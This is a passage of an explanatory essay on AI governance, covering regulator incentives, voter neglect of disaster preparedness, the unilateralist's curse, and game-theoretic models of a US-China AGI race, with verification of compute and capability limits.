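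The deadlines may still have done more good than harm, because patients got effective drugs sooner. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that more flexible timing and steady growth in the agency's resources might improve safety. An AI regulator with a deadline but too few staff could also approve models at the last minute without finishing its checks.

### Driverless cars

Regulators may react more strongly to a publicized accident involving a driverless car than to the far more common deaths in ordinary crashes. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, mostly in crashes that get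 little attention outside the local news.

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, simulated how waiting for safer driverless cars would affect road deaths. They found that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver would generally save more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some scenarios, it would save hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades. The driverless-car company Waymo has since reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

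This is only partial evidence that California was too strict. RAND's figures are forecasts, and Waymo has an interest in appearing safe. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the accident, and misrepresentation would be a good reason to suspend a company even if its cars were safe on average. Waymo kept its permits, so the public lost one supplier but could still use the technology.

### Why voters reward relief more than preparation

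Officials also get little credit for preventing disasters, because nobody can see the damage that would otherwise have occurred. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested how voters respond to federal spending on relief after natural disasters, such as payments for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences.

The study covers votes, spending and disaster damage in American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It measures changes within each county and removes national swings, so a county's long-standing loyalty to one party does not distort the result. It also adjusts for the amount of damage and the governing party's previous vote.

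Healy and Malhotra found that if disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. One extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, and the difference between the two effects was unlikely to be due to chance. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

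Preparedness spending was nevertheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising it by 1%, or about $6.7 million, prevented $49.4 million of damage during the following presidential term. That is about $7 per dollar spent, or about $15 when later years are included. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error for the first term of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. The best remaining projects may also achieve less than those the government has already funded.

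Short terms of office are an obvious explanation for why politicians neglect preparation. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 96% chance that it will not happen during a four-year term. A politician who pays for protection will therefore probably leave office before it is needed, and a successor may get the credit.

However, Healy and Malhotra's results give this explanation little support. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single term either. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending spread over three years. Longer terms might therefore do little to change politicians' incentives.

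Who receives the money seems to matter more. Relief spending won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending paid for shared benefits, so the study cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is also a shared benefit, so politicians who reduce that risk should expect few votes in return.

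A disaster can make preparation popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in their state. Late that year, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named them as the top concern. The two surveys used different questions, so interest probably fell less than these figures suggest.

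Governments may also be able to make preparation visible before a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the governing Democrats did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. The government did not choose the communities at random, so the programme may not have caused the difference.

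### Disasters too rare to learn from

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) uses the title phrase to mean the neglect of rare catastrophic risks. In an ordinary tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, each person gains by using more of a shared resource. But fishermen can see their catches shrink and agree on limits before the fish are gone. Floods also happen often enough to remind people of the danger, while nobody can learn from experience about a catastrophe that has never happened.

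Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example. They also respond weakly to very large numbers of deaths, which seem abstract. Finally, the threat of punishment does not deter people from causing a disaster that would destroy the courts. Officials are not deterred either, because they would face no election or inquiry after human extinction.

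Experts tend to worry about such risks more than the public does, but their warnings may have little effect. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models a group of people who each add to a shared harm, and an expert who cares about everyone's welfare. Each person counts only part of the harm, so the expert wants them all to cut back more than they would choose to and has a reason to exaggerate. The people know this and cannot check the warning, so they ignore it.

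In Colo's model, this breakdown occurs when there are many contributors or the possible damage is small. The model therefore gives less reason for pessimism about frontier AI, where a few developers add most of the danger and the damage could be enormous. Tests that outsiders could repeat would also help, since people would not have to take the expert's word for the danger.

### Which AI harms attract rules

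The same government can be too strict about everyday uses of AI and do too little about catastrophes. If someone makes a fake nude photograph of a pupil, the pupil's angry parents can call a local politician, while the victims of a future catastrophe cannot complain yet.

Some recent American measures fit this pattern. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) reports that state legislatures considered about 370 AI-related measures in the first half of 2026. It finds that public resistance is overwhelmingly about AI's energy needs and its use in areas such as hiring, policing and the media, and much less about whether the country should develop more capable systems. The votes against data centres in November also concerned a visible, local burden.

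| Measure | Main concern | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025 | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | Criminal penalties, and removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Disclosure, incident reports and protection for some whistleblowers |
| Federal executive order, June 2026 | Dangers of frontier models | Nothing compulsory: developers may share models with federal evaluators |
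| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Severe harm from frontier models | Transparency and safety duties |

The two state laws on frontier models do not fit well with the expectation that officials will under-prepare. Legislators passed both before any AI catastrophe had happened, although neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Koonin also reports that senior economic advisers to the president have argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety before release. Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture on human extinction does not fit that expectation either, though a minister risks much less by giving a lecture than by imposing a restriction.

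In some cases, however, visible harms led to little regulation. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order that sought to override state AI rules, many of which concern everyday uses. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a highly visible accident with a named victim, but the White House responded in September with a voluntary accord. Officials who believe that voters care most about growth, or who worry about foreign rivals, may see strict rules as a greater political risk than weak ones.

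Another explanation for the pattern, from Koonin, is that officials may leave frontier development alone because they think rules would fail, even if they take the danger seriously. A state can regulate how its own employers use AI, but it cannot easily control development that happens in many countries and is hard for inspectors to detect.

Both explanations predict many rules on the use of AI and few on its development. They differ over preparations a government can make alone, such as backup systems for hospitals in case of a large AI-assisted cyberattack. If governments neglect these too, Koonin's explanation is not enough, but nobody has yet measured such preparations systematically. The count of 370 measures does not help much, because it includes proposals that never became law and counts minor and sweeping measures equally.

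### Whether regulation could make AI more dangerous

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in his 2024 essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who worry about AI should be wary of giving governments control over it. In his view, governments respond to short-sighted voters and organised interests, and gain little by protecting foreigners or future generations. They may therefore suppress useful applications while neglecting the worst dangers, or add to those dangers through military projects.

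Suppose that, without regulation, AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. An ideal agency would halve that chance, which is worth $50 billion, and cost the public $20 billion in lost benefits, for a net gain of $30 billion. A real agency that feared visible accidents might lower the chance only to 0.9%, which is worth $10 billion, and block products worth $60 billion. The public would then lose $50 billion overall.

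A common reply is that developers have distorted incentives too. The developer in the earlier release example counted only 0.2% of the harm a catastrophe would do. Without regulation, such developers would make the decisions, so showing that governments fall short of an ideal is not enough to reject regulation.

The size of the catastrophe also matters. In that release example, the catastrophe would cost the world $500 trillion, so lowering its chance by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $500 billion, and even the clumsy agency would be worth having. People who expect AI to cause only moderate accidents have more reason to agree with Tabarrok than people who fear extinction.

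This reply fails if regulation makes catastrophe more likely, because the case against regulation then grows with the size of the potential catastrophe. That could happen if rules drove development into secret programmes, or if approval from a weak agency persuaded developers and customers to stop doing their own checks. The risks of regulation depend on the type of rule. A law that requires developers to report accidents does not keep useful products off the market, and it can help voters see neglected risks. A licensing agency can do more to prevent a catastrophe, but it can also block more products that would help people.

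Opponents of early regulation also have to consider what officials will do after a disaster. After thalidomide, Congress required drug makers to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety. A legislature that waits for an AI disaster may likewise pass a strict law that does little to prevent another.

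## Why states race, free-ride or agree to limits

A national regulator can stop developers at home but not abroad. Companies that break a contract can end up in court, but no court or police force can force the United States or China to keep a treaty. A treaty between them therefore works only if each government prefers to keep it or fears how the other would respond to a violation.

### When a rival's lead is a threat

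A company that falls behind loses customers, while a state that falls behind may lose the ability to defend itself. When one state arms for its own protection, its rivals feel less safe and arm too, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect advanced AI to make this worse. AI is harder for spies to count than planes and missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both may expect to win a war.

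A state may attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose it values peace at 50 and expects 40 from a war now. If it waits, there is a 30% chance that its rival will develop AI powerful enough to dictate terms, leaving the state with 0. Waiting is therefore worth 35, so the state attacks. It would prefer peace if the rival could credibly promise not to use its lead.

Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, helping an attacker destroy its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat attempts to find these weapons, even by AI far more intelligent than people. If he is right, a lead in AI is less threatening than many governments assume. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick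 to fire in a crisis.

### How countries' efforts add up

Governments share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, and how well they can do so depends partly on how their efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each resident builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest effort. Other public goods depend on the best effort or the total. If three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 8, the result is 2 when the weakest effort decides, 8 when the best effort decides and 15 when the total does.

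Scott Barrett extended this scheme in his book *Why Cooperate?*, and the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied it to AI. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of controlling very advanced AI as one that a single successful effort could solve. But keeping such AI from serving only one country or faction requires restraint from every country able to build it.

| What the result depends on | Barrett's example | An AI example | Main difficulty |
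|---|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Defence against asteroids | Discovering a safety technique | Deciding who pays |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Keeping copies of a dangerous model from thieves | One careless country |
| The total effort | Limiting climate change | Watching for AI-assisted attacks | Free-riding |
| Mutual restraint | Not testing nuclear weapons | Not building a dangerous system | One country that goes ahead |
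| Everyone doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | A common format for accident reports | Choosing the standard |

A country with enough at stake may provide a public good by itself. Suppose a safety technique would cost $10 billion to discover and save the United States $40 billion in expected losses. The American government would gain by paying the full cost, even if every other country free-rode. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply Olson's term "privileged group" to states in this position. But they warn that powerful states acting alone may set standards that mainly serve themselves, and may provoke more racing.

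A safety technique does little good if the most careless developer does not use it. But sharing it may be risky, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. A government might therefore keep a discovery secret even if it wanted its rival's systems to be safer.

Restraint is harder to secure than a discovery, but it is possible. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against opponents that had none. AI Impacts attributes this largely to a taboo, and suggests that a similar one could arise around superintelligence if all the countries able to build it understood the danger. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a government could train a forbidden model in secret, whereas everyone can see a nuclear explosion.

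In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum describe three kinds of solution to collective action problems: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the people involved. States have to rely mostly on self-organisation because there is no world government to regulate them. De Neufville and Baum also write that interests are usually easier to align when outsiders can be excluded from a benefit. No country can be excluded from a lower risk of extinction, but members of a treaty could reserve other benefits, such as access to advanced chips, for countries that join. The review does not treat every race as harmful, since a race might bring useful AI sooner.

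### When one mistaken government is enough

Mutual restraint can fail even if every government wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone. Each member judges for itself, sometimes mistakenly, whether the action would do good, so the most optimistic member decides what happens.

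If N members each have an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action good, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten countries each independently have a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With two countries, it is 19%. The danger therefore grows as more countries become able to build a dangerous system, even if none becomes less careful.

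The same problem can block a useful treaty. If all ten countries must ratify it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty fails 65% of the time. Similarly, Anthropic has pledged to slow down if every rival does, so a single refusal would release it from the pledge.

These figures assume that the countries' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if they read the same research and use the same tests. If all ten always made the same judgement, the chance that anyone acted would be only 10%. An intermediate case is a flawed test that has a 5% chance of misleading all ten at once, with each country otherwise having a 5.3% chance of making its own mistake. Each country still errs 10% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one acts is 45%.

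Shared mistakes also make a vote less useful. If ten countries judged independently and acted only when at least six approved, they would approve the harmful action about once in 7,000 cases. With the flawed test, they would approve it at least 5% of the time. Relying on the same evaluators may therefore make countries less likely to act alone but more likely to approve a harmful action together.

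Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that governments share their evidence, or that each demand stronger evidence before acting when many others could act too. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is positive. With four actors, each should wait until its estimate exceeds zero by the typical size of an error. In 1974, biologists jointly suspended some research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference in 1975 produced safety guidelines.

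A common objection is that much progress has come from people who acted against prevailing opinion. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this case from the historical record, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done well in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much. The objection is stronger for a new medicine, which doctors can withdraw if it fails, than for an AI system that nobody can switch off.

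Real governments also want to gain an advantage for themselves. They may therefore build a dangerous system even when they judge the danger correctly.

### Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma

People who want the United States to race usually argue that China will go ahead whatever America does, and that the winner could gain lasting military and economic power. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could even make relations between the powers more stable.

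A state can also argue for racing on safety grounds. If its rival's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its own only 10%, everyone would benefit if it finished first. But the argument fails if racing makes both countries so careless that each system's risk rises above 20%.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models when racing benefits a country. Two countries each choose between a moderate pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c from accidents, misuse or war.

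Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. A country that accelerates alone gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20, or 76, minus the expected loss.

| | Expected loss of 10 | Expected loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 66, the other 34 | 46, the other 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

With an expected loss of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With an expected loss of 30, a country does best by matching its rival, as in a stag hunt, and mutual restraint is stable. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

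(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by improving its chance of being first, here 0.2 × 80 = 16. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 for each country, mutual restraint becomes stable once acceleration carries more than an 8% risk of catastrophe (16/200). This threshold depends on how much winning is worth.

| Advantage of being first (A − B) | Risk above which mutual restraint is stable |
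|---|---|
| 40 | 4% |
| 80 | 8% |
| 180 | 18% |

Two people who both put the risk at 10% can therefore disagree about which game the countries are playing. One may expect the winner to dominate the world and see a prisoner's dilemma, while the other expects the loser to copy the technology within months, as analysts who stress espionage do, and sees a stag hunt. Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence also implies that the winner would gain less.

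The model treats any benefit from earlier AI as part of the prize. If both countries also gained 20 from an earlier arrival, perhaps through new medicines, their net loss would fall from 30 to 10, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma. If the gain exceeded 30, both would be better off racing.

### Different beliefs and too little trust

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments hold the same beliefs. If the United States instead put the risk at 5% and China put it at 15%, the United States would accelerate whatever China did. China would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knew the American view, it would accelerate too. The less worried government therefore sets the pace, much as the most eager developer does in Polborn's model. To change the outcome, China would have to persuade the United States that the risk was higher, which would be difficult because China would also gain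 if an overcautious rival slowed down.

Even when both governments see the risk as high, each needs some confidence that the other will hold back, though it needs less as the danger grows. In the stag hunt with an expected loss of 30, a government does better at a moderate pace only if the chance that its rival also holds back is above 16/30, or 53%. If acceleration carried a 50% risk of catastrophe, the expected loss would be 100 and the threshold would fall to 16%.

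As with companies, the need for trust depends partly on whether each additional developer adds its own danger. The example so far assumes that a second accelerating country adds none. If each country could lose control of its own system, a second accelerating country might add another 20 to the expected loss. A country whose rival accelerated would then do better to hold back, because joining in would improve its prospects in the race by 16 but add 20 to its expected loss. If the expected loss from the first programme were 30, each country would hold back whatever the other did.

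### A race that lasts for years

Governments can revise their choices before AGI arrives, so Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and if it does not, the two countries receive the returns from ordinary AI. They can agree on a moderate pace and threaten to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement.

Suppose the expected loss is 10, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In every round before AGI, each country earns 5 if both go at a moderate pace and 4 if both accelerate, because rushing wastes money. A country that accelerates alone earns 6. The threat of punishment then supports restraint as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below about 60%. Above that, AGI would probably arrive before the punishment mattered to a country that cheated.

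A round here is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. If inspectors can detect an accelerated programme in three months instead of two years, AGI is much less likely to arrive before the other country responds. The example favours restraint because it assumes that two countries earn more when both move at a moderate pace than when both move fast. If both earned more by moving fast, the threat of retaliation would be much weaker.

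RAND's later work is less optimistic that repeated interaction leads to cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeated rounds, the prospect of destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

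Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This threat could restrain states that don't trust each other, since a government that expected sabotage would gain little by racing. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible, because neither side has an adequate way to carry it out short of using nuclear weapons. The threat is also meant to prevent war, but a failed or mistaken attack could start one.

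### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The two countries in RAND's model know how much danger acceleration brings, but in reality nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how uncertainty about a danger threshold affects cooperation.

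Five hundred students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. The students first announced how many chips they thought the group should buy and how many they would buy themselves. These pledges were not binding, and the students then made their real choices without seeing one another's.

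Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only the range from which a computer would draw the number afterwards.

| Chips needed | Results for the ten groups | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
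| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, as the theory predicted. When the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip within it raises the chance of safety by 10 percentage points. Including the €0.05 return, that chip is worth €1.55 to the student who buys it, so it is worth paying €1. When the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip raises the chance by only 5 points and is worth €0.80 to the buyer, so the student keeps the euro, even though the chip would be worth €8 to the whole group.

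The dividing line is about 16 chips, which is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip (15/0.95). Inside the line, students who trust one another have a reason to keep their pledges, but outside it each student gains by leaving the last expensive chips to others, which puts the group in a prisoner's dilemma.

A later study, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, notes that even an uncertain threshold encourages more cooperation than no threshold. Its experiment also tested warnings that narrowed the range of possible thresholds during the game. A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not help much, but groups told that it lay between $108 and $132 began to cooperate significantly more. According to Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*, a warning has to narrow the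 uncertainty to within about 10% of the true threshold to be useful.

AI research is nowhere near that precise. Experts disagree about whether today's methods could produce an uncontrollable system, let alone how much computing power it would take. The experiments therefore suggest that fear alone will not make governments stop just short of the danger.

A larger possible loss could change this. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough for cooperation. Human extinction would be a far greater loss, so governments that took it seriously might hold back even if the science were very uncertain. In earlier experiments, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation, so governments may not need to agree on exactly how bad a catastrophe would be.

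They could also replace the unknown danger point with a known limit of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty. A treaty on AI could limit computing power and deny advanced chips to any country that exceeded the limit. The limit might not match the actual danger point, but each government would know exactly when it would face the penalty.

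The comparison with AI is loose. The students were equals who could not hide what they had done, while the United States and China lead all other countries and keep much of their work secret. The two countries may also find it easier to negotiate than ten strangers with one chance to cooperate.

### What the two governments have said

The American government has mostly treated AI as a race to win. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 had stressed national leadership. The White House Accord set no limit on speed, and no law had followed it by early December.

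American restrictions on exports of advanced chips may slow China, giving the United States more time to be careful without losing its lead. But they may also convince China that the United States wants to dominate it, which would give it a reason to hurry. If Chinese developers are already as far behind as ChinaTalk estimates, the United States could probably delay briefly and still be ahead.

Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the assumption that China will race whatever the United States does could become self-fulfilling, because an American race effort would give China a reason to start its own. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries. A sceptic could answer that intentions can change quickly and that a secret programme would be hard to detect.

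American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was relatively easy to make because neither country wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, and it did not limit how fast either could develop AI. Talks about accidents could be similarly useful without slowing either country's development. A government that learned how a rival's system had escaped control could check its own systems, and might revise its estimate of the risk.

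### What verification would have to show

For an agreement on speed to work, each country would need evidence that the other was holding back, because in every version of RAND's model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

Computing power is the easiest thing to inspect, because advanced chips come from few factories and large data centres use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would have to find out how many chips each country had, where they were, and whether anyone was using them for a training run above the agreed limit. They would also have to look for hidden data centres.

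If the agreement limited capability instead, inspectors would need access to unreleased models, including those that developers use only for their own research. They would have to confirm that the model they tested was the developer's most capable and was not hiding its abilities, without learning enough to help a rival copy or steal it.

Imperfect inspections can be enough to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that cheats alone expects 66, compared with 60 if both keep the agreement. If inspectors catch it early, its rival accelerates too and each gets 50. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement if the chance of being caught in time exceeds 37.5%. If the prize for being first were 200 instead of 100, that chance would need to exceed 72%. Governments that expect more from winning need better inspections before they can trust an agreement.

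False alarms can also end an agreement. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a violation, and each report ended the agreement, the agreement would have a 40% chance of collapsing within ten years even if nobody cheated. A joint body that investigated reports before either country responded could reduce this risk, though it would give a country that really was cheating more time.

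### Countries without leading developers

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They would suffer most of the deaths in a global catastrophe, but their governments have little influence over how fast either country develops advanced AI. Blomquist and colleagues warn that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and those that mainly use it can leave cooperation on safety to a few decision-makers.

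A vote among the countries able to build a dangerous system would not solve this. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of three capable actors favour an action, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest there may be moral grounds for giving everyone affected a vote. A wider vote would also include governments that chose not to develop the technology because they thought it too dangerous.

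Other countries may not want slower development. A country with few doctors may gain more than a rich country from an AI system that diagnoses illness, and lose more if an agreement delays it. Strict safety requirements could also keep poorer countries from building their own systems. Blomquist and colleagues therefore want safety measures to leave room for goals such as reducing poverty, and note that export restrictions could divide the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots".

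Some of these countries have more influence than the size of their AI industries suggests. A Dutch company is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. The European Union can set conditions for access to its market. Countries with cheap electricity could refuse to host data centres for developers that exceed an agreed limit, or could attract those developers by staying outside the agreement.
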